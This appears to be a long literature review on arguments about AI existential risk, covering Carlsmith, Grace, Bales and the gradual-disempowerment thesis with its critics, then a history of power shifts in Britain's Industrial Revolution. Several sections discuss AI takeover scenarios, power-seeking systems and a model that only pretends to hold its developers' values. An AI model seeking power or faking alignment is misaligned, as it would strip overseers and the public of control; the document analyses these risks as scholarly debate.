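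Several readers thought Carlsmith's method made the risk look too small. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the report, suspected him of the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone splits a claim into many uncertain steps and multiplies their probabilities down to almost nothing. Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to go wrong. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, for instance if someone built such a system out of scientific curiosity, but he doubted that the cases he had in mind made up more than about half the risk. He also said his estimates ranged from 0.1% to 40%, so nobody should rely heavily on the 5% figure.

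*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a different objection, that asking only how a catastrophe might come about could bias everyone's estimates downwards. The reviewer would rather ask how likely people are to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This seems a fair worry about the total, but it matters less for the conditional calculation, which mainly helps show where people disagree.

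### What kind of goals

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for gaps in arguments of this kind. Grace objects that "goal-directed" can mean very different things.

Economists call a system a utility maximiser if it always does whatever best serves one objective. For many objectives, such a system would have a use for practically every resource in the universe. But a system can also pursue a goal much more loosely. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy the house very reliably and never look for strange new ways to keep it tidy. An AI system could likewise plan for Walmart's profits much as a manager does, without ever considering nanotechnology that manipulates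 shoppers' brains.

Companies want agents because agents are useful. If all-out maximisers do damage whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, customers will prefer something tamer. Employers often make the same choice when they hire people who follow the rules over people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace argues that the argument for catastrophe doesn't establish how strong the pressure towards agency is or how much agency a disaster takes, though she doesn't conclude from this that agents will be harmless.

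One of the futures she sketches, in which there is little demand for agents, is now outdated because companies sell them, including the ones whose reliability Narayanan measured. But an agent that can finish a week's office work may still be nothing like a maximiser.

Much of this objection does not apply to Carlsmith's argument, because he explicitly avoids assuming that his systems maximise anything, that their goals are simple or long-term, or that they plan all the time. He assumes only that they plan well enough for people to predict their behaviour from their objectives. But this weaker assumption also weakens his argument, because the more loosely an agent pursues its objective, the less reason there is to expect it to take every chance to gain power.

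A system also has less reason to seek power if its goals are short-term. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't stop to raise money for lessons. Grace doubts that companies have much reason to train systems with very long-term goals, since people rarely plan a hundred years ahead. Cotra would answer that, in her scenario, Magma trains Alex for ambitious, open-ended research, which requires long plans. Neither knows how far ahead a system must plan before a takeover becomes worthwhile to it.

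Grace also questions how different an AI system's values would be from human ones. Like Garfinkel, she points out that image generators that learned to draw faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. A system that learned human values as accurately might differ from any given person no more than other people do. She makes an exception for a model that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want. Cotra's Alex is close to such a model.

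### Whether cleverer means more powerful

Grace argues that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and coordination, and only a little from individual intelligence. In Grace's comparison, a Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. A system somewhat cleverer than any one person therefore shouldn't be able to out-invent a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with help from the mathematician John von Neumann.

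What an individual gets from society also depends on what others allow. If AI systems can't own property, vote or earn wages, the income from their work goes to their owners, and the systems gain power slowly or not at all. People may also be reluctant to give important jobs to systems whose values they can't check.

Even a system that could take over might find it a poor plan. Grace says that ruling the universe would probably help her find good romance, but it would be so absurdly difficult that the idea isn't worth considering. For a takeover to be the best way to pursue most goals, it would have to be enormously easier for AI systems than for her.

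Cotra's scenario partly answers this. Magma runs perhaps a million copies of Alex, so they should be compared with a whole society of researchers. Magma gives them internet access, and might let them spend money, because that makes them more useful. As they pull further ahead of humans, a takeover gets easier. Grace accepts that enough AI labour could take control. But someone would have to show how much AI labour there would be, how much of it would serve the systems' own goals, and how quickly it would grow. A feedback loop alone doesn't establish any of this, since technology already helps people improve technology without causing explosive growth.

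She also argues that the case for catastrophe proves too much. Corporations pursue goals that don't match humanity's, can do things no individual can, and seek power. By the same reasoning, they should take the future away from humans, yet hardly anyone expects them to, although they cause real problems. Carlsmith, who had discussed these questions with Grace, had already replied in his 2021 report that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them. Neither would be true of a corporation made up entirely of AI systems. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on how much these agents differ from people and how far they surpass them, which are the quantities Grace wants someone to measure.

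Grace ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. She doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### From powerful AI to powerless humans

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues that AI systems could acquire a great deal of power without humans losing it. He distinguishes power over people, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to do things. AI systems might seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, but this is a reason to seek the power to do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and her patients can also do more than before.

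Humans might still lose power as a result of what AI systems do to get it or use it. Bales describes three forms of disempowerment:

- Domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter and friends.
- Disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

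Disenfranchisement is closest to the loss of control in catastrophic arguments. Severe incapacitation would be absolute disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense.

Moderate disempowerment takes much less AI power than radical disempowerment. If AI systems ran the army and the economy and were far more capable than people, they could control people whenever they chose. Bales thinks this ability alone would plausibly count as domination. People might still live much as they do now. An AI system could direct their labour by getting rich and paying them wages, and it could protect itself by keeping a few dangerous technologies out of their hands, as governments already do.

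Bales thinks the risk of large-scale incapacitation or disenfranchisement depends heavily on whether AI systems have what he calls broadly-scoped goals. A stock-trading system has a narrow goal if it only has to advise on a particular trade within the next minute, and a broad one if it has to make as much money as possible, forever, by any means. The narrow goal gives the system no reason to influence the future of civilisation, but a system with the broad goal might treat even slight human interference as a threat and every spare resource as something to take.

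Domination also depends on how capable the systems are. An AI system might want power over humans because it can use their labour, or because they could shut it down. A weak system couldn't get that power, and an overwhelmingly strong one would gain little from human labour and have little reason to fear human anger. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone, and isn't sure it exists. If systems improve gradually, they might pass through it and disempower humanity only for a while. Even within the zone, a system might do better by trading with people than by coercing them, because people would fight back and could form alliances with other AI systems.

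A system with unlimited goals could also ruin people without aiming to rule them, by taking the resources they need. In Yudkowsky's version, it would have another use for the atoms in their bodies. This scenario doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but the system has to be both immensely capable and insatiable. In a gentler scenario, humans keep the Earth and flourish on it while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. Bales would call this disenfranchisement, since humanity would have no say in most of what civilisation did, though he admits that some people wouldn't call it disempowerment.

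Bales concedes that if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right to expect vastly superior systems with unbounded goals, the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong. He considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. If AI sets off the research explosion in Cotra's definition, compressing decades of progress into months, extreme capability arrives early, and people have only a short time in which trade or alliances could protect them. In a slower transformation, that period could last for decades, and people might use it to correct their systems.

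Bales leaves aside what a large number of modest systems might do together. None of them would need a boundless goal or a plan to seize anything. Each would take only a little of what people live on, but together they could deplete it, even if no single system could.

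## The view that replacing human labour is enough

Bales left open what many modest AI systems might do together. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that such systems could end human control without seeking power. They think people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government because machines become more competitive at the work people now do there.

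Their argument drops most of what Cotra and Carlsmith assume about AI. It doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, coordinated power-seeking or deception, and it could apply even if each AI system did what its owner asked. It instead assumes that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people's work, that competition will push institutions to stop depending on it, and that governments and public opinion will fail to stop the process.

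Others had made parts of this argument before. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that humans would find it increasingly hard to control a world where machines did nearly all productive work, including management and investment. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes him among those who probably endorse a similar argument. The closest forerunner is Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He suggested that machine learning would make society better at getting whatever it can measure, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. He also thought training could produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow catastrophe, but their argument does not depend on greedy patterns.

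Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a similar process in 2023. In their scenario, companies automate their internal work to move faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are quicker. Eventually they form a "production web" that has no commercial reason to protect people. Critch later estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and go extinct as a result.

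### Why the economy serves people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for societies as well as for AI. An economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are now fairly well aligned with people, but nothing about them guarantees this.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
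3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on each other, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they become misaligned together, humans will probably be disempowered, perhaps so severely that they can't feed or protect themselves.

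The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with a cup of coffee. A person in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all do their jobs, mostly out of self-interest. None of them has to care about the customer. They serve her because she has money, and she has money mainly because other people will pay for her work.

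In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. (These shares overlap because the first is a share of spending and the second a share of income.) Humans therefore provide most of the demand and much of the supply. If AI replaces their labour, most people lose their main source of income. Unless they own machines or receive state support, they also lose most of their influence over what the economy produces.

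People also steer the economy deliberately, through boycotts, strikes and donations. Kulveit and colleagues think this matters much less than ordinary buying and working. Deliberate steering would also get harder, because a harmful industry that couldn't recruit people could use AI workers instead, and a union has little leverage over an employer that doesn't need its members.

This is why they don't accept the Industrial Revolution as a reassuring precedent. Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over particular tasks, such as weaving and washing clothes, and people moved to other work. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do, whereas an AI system could do both. Workers won the vote during industrialisation while factories and armies still needed them, so we can't infer from their success what would have happened if nobody had needed them.

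That is a good reply to anyone who relies on the precedent, but it also weakens the argument it defends. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that we have never seen these systems run without people, so nobody has observed how much the economy serves people because it needs their work, and how much because of laws and habits that might survive without that need.

### Four pressures to replace people

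Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that could push firms to replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result.

The most familiar argument for this view is about competition. If AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investments or supply chains, a company that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is true of requiring human approval for every decision, but they expect lighter checks to survive.

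AI systems are also much easier to multiply than experts. Training an engineer takes years, but a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing power. This gives investors a reason to prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

A third pressure is legal. Employers must follow minimum wage and workplace safety rules for human workers and pay social security contributions for them. AI systems have few equivalent costs, and regulators may be slow to introduce any.

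Finally, people may stop investing in human skills before AI can replace them. A student who expects machines to do all translation soon has less reason to learn languages, and an agency that expects the same has less reason to train her. This leaves fewer good translators, so the agency needs AI more than it otherwise would.

The first three pressures depend on AI being good enough to do the work. Narayanan found that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy, which gives firms a reason to keep their staff for now and weakens the pressure from competition in particular. The last pressure depends on what people expect AI to do, so it could begin before AI is good enough.

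Replacement may also be hard to see at first. *Who's in Charge?* describes an intermediate stage in which people working alone compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. The teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. Important economic and cultural work could then drift away from what people value, and employment statistics wouldn't show it because everyone involved would still have a job.

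AI Impacts counters that people already own software that is far better than they are at what it does, and that this software makes many "decisions" for them without disempowering them. A driver who follows a route planner still chooses where to go. This is true of each tool separately, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about the combined effect when AI systems also choose suppliers, hire staff and plan investments, too quickly for anyone to follow.

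### The same mechanism in government and culture

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need has done a lot to make states responsive to their citizens. States paid for schools because they wanted a skilled workforce, and had a reason to extend political rights when they wanted a motivated army. Even a totalitarian government needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or let others overthrow it.

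AI could remove each of these dependencies. Taxes would come mainly from the profits of AI systems. Automated surveillance and weapons could stop a protest early, without officers who might sympathise with it. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help. Governments would still have reasons to adopt these systems. Rival states would gain an advantage if they didn't, and AI systems are cheaper than officials and don't take bribes or build up power of their own.

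The best evidence for this view comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. These governments depend less on their citizens, the citizens take less part in politics, and the rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. This supports the claim that governments neglect people they don't need. But humans still run rentier states, so the example shows how most people might lose influence to a few others and is much weaker evidence that the rulers would lose control too.

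The argument about culture is less familiar. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread, roughly as genes do. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts. An ideology could do terrible harm, but if it ruined the community that held it, it usually disappeared too. AI systems that produce ideas and pass them on to each other would remove this limit. A critic who doubts most of the argument accepts this part of it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

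Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive and occasionally hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in unrelated systems, including one from Meta. Sydney did little harm, but it may be an early case of a cultural pattern that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily.

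People would have their own reasons to let AI into culture. AI companions can offer more patience and affection than most people get from others, and AI can tailor a song or a story to one listener very cheaply. As more social life passes through these systems, people who avoid them give up more. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and they might have much less time to become wary of convincing fake videos or very charming artificial partners.

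### How the changes reinforce each other

One objection is that these systems keep each other in check. Governments regulate companies, and voters who dislike the result can elect a different government. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the systems can just as easily influence each other in harmful ways. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape public policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have the same incentive, and growing wealth to act on it.

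A remedy in one area can also do damage in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the profits and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the government for income while it no longer depends on their taxes, which gives the state more leverage over them. Similarly, giving the state power to protect people from manipulative AI content would also give it more power over what they read and say.

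*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the process begins with culture. On this account, people's values determine how they govern, governments determine how firms may use AI, and wider use of AI changes people's values again. As evidence, the paper says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only a 2014 work on algorithms, which is weak support for such a large claim. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that trouble in one system tends to spread, so the process need not begin with culture.

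The strength of these links is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues give historical examples of each, but they don't estimate whether the harmful effects would outweigh the corrective ones. The tobacco industry's campaign lasted for decades, but governments eventually restricted smoking.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now. Human labour's share of output falls towards zero, but people live well on investments or government payments. AI systems direct more and more of the economy, until most activity serves purposes that people neither chose nor understand, such as building enormous computing facilities. Elections still take place, but politicians have less and less effect on what happens, and they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

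Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach more people. Those cultures are flourishing in some ways, but they have little influence over the states around them.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is wealthy. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become expensive even as total output rises. Firms stop maintaining supply chains that serve only humans, because other customers pay more. Entertainment might still be nearly free. At this stage people would be like cattle on an industrial farm, living within a system they can't understand or influence.

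The relative form counts as loss of control if people can no longer direct or correct the institutions they live under. It would be easy to miss because growth would be high and wages might rise for a while before collapsing, as they do in one economic model the paper uses. Kulveit and colleagues regard even this outcome as an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might not agree.

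Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people without influence have no way to defend their share of resources. The same reasoning is meant to show that the loss would be permanent, because people would have much less power to correct their institutions by voting, striking, protesting or, as a last resort, rebelling. But dependence on AI doesn't by itself make the loss permanent, because people might still have a realistic way to take back control of decisions.

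### Whether AI systems would need to collude

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on Marginal Revolution. He called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was very far from convinced.

He began by asking when humans were ever in control. Nobody planned the course of cultural or economic history, so there may be no control to lose. Kulveit and colleagues can accept most of this. They claim only that today's institutions broadly serve human preferences and that people influence those institutions, and this influence can fall even if it was never complete.

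Cowen also expected AI to be decentralised. People were already copying the Chinese company DeepSeek's models for very small sums, so he saw no reason why many humans shouldn't own AI systems that check each other. He argued that a single person today would have almost no bargaining power if the rest of society united against her, with or without AI, but that people hardly ever collude in this way. Cowen found no real argument in the paper that AI systems would collude against humans, and he thought Chinese and American systems, in particular, were unlikely to. He concluded that "checks and balances forever" was by far the more likely outcome.

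This would be a strong objection to the claim that machines will unite to seize power, but the process Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no agreement. If each firm replaces its staff to keep up with its rivals, the result is the same as if the firms had conspired to do it. Decentralisation could even make this worse, because more competitors would have to show restraint.

The point about the lone individual, who is safe although no particular person needs her, is harder to dismiss. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that people like her enforce the laws that protect her, and that the economy and the state need such people in general. The two sides disagree about whether those laws would still protect her if that need disappeared, and neither has direct evidence.

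### Whether aligned advisers would prevent it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mainly objects that AI systems that really do what people want could warn them about what was happening and help them stop it. The critic thinks that the most convincing versions of the scenario either still depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in the hands of a few people. He can imagine all humans losing power even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

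He argues that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that perhaps dozens of people control them. Those people want to keep their power. With truthful, superintelligent assistants, they would learn well in advance that their choices were leading to disaster. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and their AI systems could help them negotiate. He finds it hard to see why they would all compete until none of them had any power left.

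Defenders of the argument doubt that such people control their institutions as fully as this suggests. The British tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government uses it. An AI system that serves a government department might likewise follow the department's interests while its human head approved whatever the system proposed. If it obeyed the head personally, it would give one person much more power than the constitution allows, and others would resist. (The comparison with kings also helps the other side, since English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution. They noticed.)

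Good advice can also fail to help, as it often has with climate change. Each leader might understand that everyone is handing over too much to AI and still expect to lose by stopping alone. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that can represent people's interests faithfully, but they argue that aligning each system with its user would not be enough, because every system could follow its instructions while the users kept competing.

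The critic himself constructed a stronger version of the scenario, in which people don't want the warnings. About twenty companies sell advanced AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some people still choose truthful systems, but the others treat their warnings as an attack on their own status. More and more resources go to AI activity that nobody really values. He found this version more convincing than he had expected. It assumes AI systems that don't seek power but aren't fully honest or loyal either, and he doubted that they would stay that way, because developers would have millions of AI systems working on alignment.

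The objection considerably weakens the claim that nobody would remain in charge, but has much less force against the claim that most people would lose their influence, which the critic largely accepts. He credits Kulveit and colleagues with a new account of how power could become concentrated without anyone setting out to seize it. But if a few humans still direct the AI systems, the result is oligarchy rather than a loss of control by all humans. Replacing human labour is therefore enough for a serious argument that most people would be disempowered. The argument that all humans would lose control also requires either competition that the most powerful people can't restrain or AI systems that fail to serve even them.

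### Whether resistance would stop it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and treat society as a passive audience. They mention revolt mainly to say that an AI-equipped security force could prevent it.

Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised opposition. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines during the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. Jedlička finds early signs of similar opposition to AI in strikes in the creative industries, hunger strikes, and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He can imagine politics dividing between people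 whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people whom AI has displaced.

Jedlička also expects different countries to take different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be "global and permanent". The European Union has stricter AI law and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over its economy. Fear of advanced AI could also change which systems get built. Jedlička calls a sufficiently large reaction of this kind a "social singularity", and it could come before the technology that people fear.

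Jedlička slightly overstates what Kulveit and colleagues leave out. They discuss ways to resist, including mandatory human oversight, limits on AI ownership of assets and taxes on AI revenue, and they say intervention is still possible. But they expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms and countries gain by getting round it. If some countries hold back, the strongest economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence.

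Jedlička's examples also don't suggest that resistance would stop the process. He accepts that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing Riots were often short-lived, and Britain went on mechanising. Governments might also suppress a revolt and become stronger. He allows that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest began.

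Resistance is therefore more likely to change the course of the process than to halt it, but that could be enough to keep humans in control. People don't have to prevent AI from doing most of the work if they can keep command of the army, courts they can understand, and elections that still decide something. Unions in the creative industries have already demanded protective rules on AI. Jedlička uses the British Parliament's 1846 settlement of a dispute over the width of railway tracks to show how a single political decision can shape an industry for generations. An early rule that protects human authority might become similarly hard to remove.

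Much depends on when people act. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a government has to listen to taxpayers and soldiers as long as it can't replace them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where human influence comes from, people who wait until AI has taken most of the jobs will have very little left to withhold in exchange for concessions.

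## Who gained and lost power in the Industrial Revolution

Humans were still in charge after the Industrial Revolution, but power had shifted substantially between groups. Landowners dominated British politics in 1770 but no longer did by the early twentieth century. Handloom weavers went from comfort to destitution within a generation, while most working men eventually got the vote. Whether humans' continued control of steam is a reason to expect them to keep control of AI depends on which humans kept control then, and why.

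### A slow transition

The change was slow, though enormous in the end. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that British output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, and by about 0.9% a year over the next thirty years. By 1860 it was 64% higher than in 1770. Historians once estimated much faster growth, around 1.3% a year for 1800 to 1830, but better data have brought the figure down.

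Steam power was especially slow to raise productivity. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, yet Crafts finds that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Early engines burned so much coal that they weren't worth using for most purposes. Steam's largest contribution came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after the patent.

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) also find a gradual acceleration, with productivity growing by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Broadberry (2020) points out in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that British income per head grew slightly more slowly after 1800 than in the decades after the Black Death. Incomes rose in the fourteenth century because so many people had died, which left more land for each survivor,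 whereas nineteenth-century incomes rose while the population was growing rapidly, and they kept rising.

This pace gave people time to respond, though they often used it badly. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes the Factory Act of 1833 as arguably one of the first enforceable limits on child labour in factories. Parliament passed it about sixty years after the first cotton-spinning machines appeared. Cotra's scenario packs decades of innovation into months, so a legislature that slow would act long after the changes had happened.

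### Weavers and other workers

Mechanised spinning was good for weavers at first. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, but by about 1795 machines had reduced this to 300. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe how plentiful, cheap yarn created well-paid work weaving it into cloth on handlooms at home. Many former spinners took up the trade. In its golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

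Then factories mechanised weaving too. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Parliamentary investigators calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly pay would buy. The average fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

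This time, the displaced weavers had no neighbouring trade to move into. In 1820, power-loom factories employed about 11,000 weavers, while about 240,000 people still worked handlooms. Crafts reports that 43,000 handloom weavers were left by 1850.

They could do little about it politically. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, had no seat in Parliament. Weavers petitioned for help and got very little. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

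Economic historians agree about the weavers but not about workers in general. Robert Allen gives the pessimistic account, calling the early nineteenth century "Engels' pause" because output rose while wages hardly did. Acemoglu and Johnson largely agree with him, finding that real wages across the economy were roughly flat from the late 1700s to 1820 and probably didn't start rising until the 1830s.

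Crafts accepts Allen's figures for what wages could buy. He disputes how far productivity ran ahead of them. One popular account has output per worker rising by 46% between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12%. On his figures, which start in 1770, the rises by 1840 were 44% and 27%. He also disputes the claim that workers' share of national income fell, as Allen's estimates from 2009 imply:

| Year | Wages, Allen (% of income) | Wages, 2020 revision (% of income) | Land rents (% of income) |
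|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 21.8 |
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| 1830 | 49.9 | 60.7 | 15.1 |
| 1860 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 8.5 |

The gap comes mostly from which prices are used to adjust wages. Living standards depend on the prices of what workers bought, which was largely food, while labour's share of national income should be calculated using the prices of what the economy produced. Britain produced a great deal of cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper, so the two sets of prices give different results. Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought because nobody had yet compiled the data on output prices. This seems a good reason to prefer the revised estimate of labour's share, but the revision doesn't change the finding that living standards grew slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute that slow growth to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down.

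The dispute has limited bearing on the question of control, because even on Allen's figures, wages still made up 44% of national income in 1860. Employers were still far from replacing workers in general, even though they had replaced the weavers.

### Landowners

Landowners kept their land, but rents fell from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860, while profits rose from 17.2% to 31.3%. Crafts calls this a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich.

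Landowners' political losses came later and more slowly. They had dominated the eighteenth-century Parliament, and the Reform Act of 1832 left them with plenty of influence because 123 constituencies still had fewer than a thousand voters, which made patronage easy. But in the 1840s Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, tariffs that had kept rents high by raising grain prices. The secret ballot of 1872 made it harder for landlords to control how their tenants voted, though a government survey that decade found that a few thousand people still owned more than half of the country. By 1911 the House of Commons could override the House of Lords.

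Landowners lost power relative to other groups, though most of them remained very comfortable. They still owned the land that had once made them powerful, but land had become a smaller part of the economy, and other groups had gained the means to outvote them.

### Colonised and enslaved people

Humans stayed in charge during the Industrial Revolution, but that is little comfort for much of the world, where the people in charge were foreigners.

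Europe's advantage over Asia began before industrialisation. The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, had taken control of Bengal by 1765, when hardly any factories existed. According to Broadberry, the richest part of Europe also pulled clearly ahead of the richest part of China in the eighteenth century. Industry then widened the gap. Indian spinners were reputed to be the most productive in the world in the early 1700s, but no hand spinner could compete with machines that did the same work in under a hundredth of the time. British rule in India lasted until 1947.

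Cotton also depended on slavery. The American crop, which became the main supply for Britain's mills, grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson criticise economic historians who describe this boom without mentioning that it relied on more intense slavery, or that planters forced enslaved people to move across the Deep South.

Enslaved workers were indispensable to cotton, the most dynamic industry of the age, but had almost no influence over it. Being needed gives workers power only if they can withhold their work, and planters used violence to stop enslaved workers from doing so.

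### Horses

Horses, the usual example of workers whom machines replaced altogether, grew in number during the steam age. Britain had just over a million in 1811 and more than 3 million in 1901, according to the National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War*. Trains took over long journeys, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled cabs and carts through towns and hauled coal underground.

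The internal combustion engine could do these remaining jobs. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, says the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell to under 2 million by 1924. He notes that every horse could have stayed in work at some wage, but that this wage was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Farms replaced horses more slowly. The number of horses used for farming fell by 28% between 1901 and 1931, according to agricultural censuses on the historical statistics site A Vision of Britain.

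Horses never controlled anything, so their decline is evidence about employment, not political power. They also couldn't own property, learn new trades or riot. The comparison is useful mainly for its timing. An observer in 1890 could have pointed to eighty years in which the numbers of machines and horses had both grown, but would have been wrong to expect the next machine to increase the number of horses too.

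### Why people as a whole stayed in control

Whenever one group lost power in this period, other people gained it. Factory owners gained power at the expense of weavers, and industrial cities at the expense of country estates. Machines gained no power, because they had no aims. A power loom couldn't decide what to weave, or object when its owner stopped it or a rioter smashed it.

Machines also needed people to run them. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home, but the mill still had to employ him. Growth created other work too. Crafts reports that the share of families in the lower middle class rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. The economist David Ricardo, who had once thought that machinery could only help workers, wrote in a letter of 1821 that if machines could do all the work that people did, "there would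 be no demand for labor".

Governments needed people too. The cavalry at Peterloo obeyed, but rulers couldn't always count on that. In Germany in 1918, army units revolted, and the old elite gave way to a democratic republic.

We can't separate these two explanations using this history, because throughout the Industrial Revolution machines had no aims and employers and armies needed people. Either condition may have been enough to keep humans in control, or both may have been necessary. AI might remove one without the other.

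### Why elites gave workers the vote

The best-known account of how workers gained political power is Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), which argues that elites extended the vote mainly because workers could threaten revolution.

In their model, a rich minority holds power and a poor majority can occasionally threaten to overthrow it. When a threat arises, the rich can offer money, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote is a more credible offer because it lets the poor set future taxes themselves.

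In simplified notation, let *y* be a poor person's own income in each period, and *T* the most that taxes on the rich could add to it. With the vote, the poor person gets *y* + *T* every period. Without it, *T* arrives only when revolt threatens, which happens with probability *q* in any period. An offer of money during a crisis is therefore worth as much as a steady income of

*y* + *T* − *β*(1 − *q*)*T*,

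where *β* is the weight that people give to the next period compared with this one. The subtracted term is the money that the poor expect to lose in quiet times. If a successful revolt would be worth a steady income of *R* to each of them, and the offer is worth less than *R*, money won't keep the peace and the rich have to share power.

In the model, when threats are frequent (*q* is high), the rich will have to keep paying, so the poor can trust them to do so even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before full democracy, while Britain extended the franchise.

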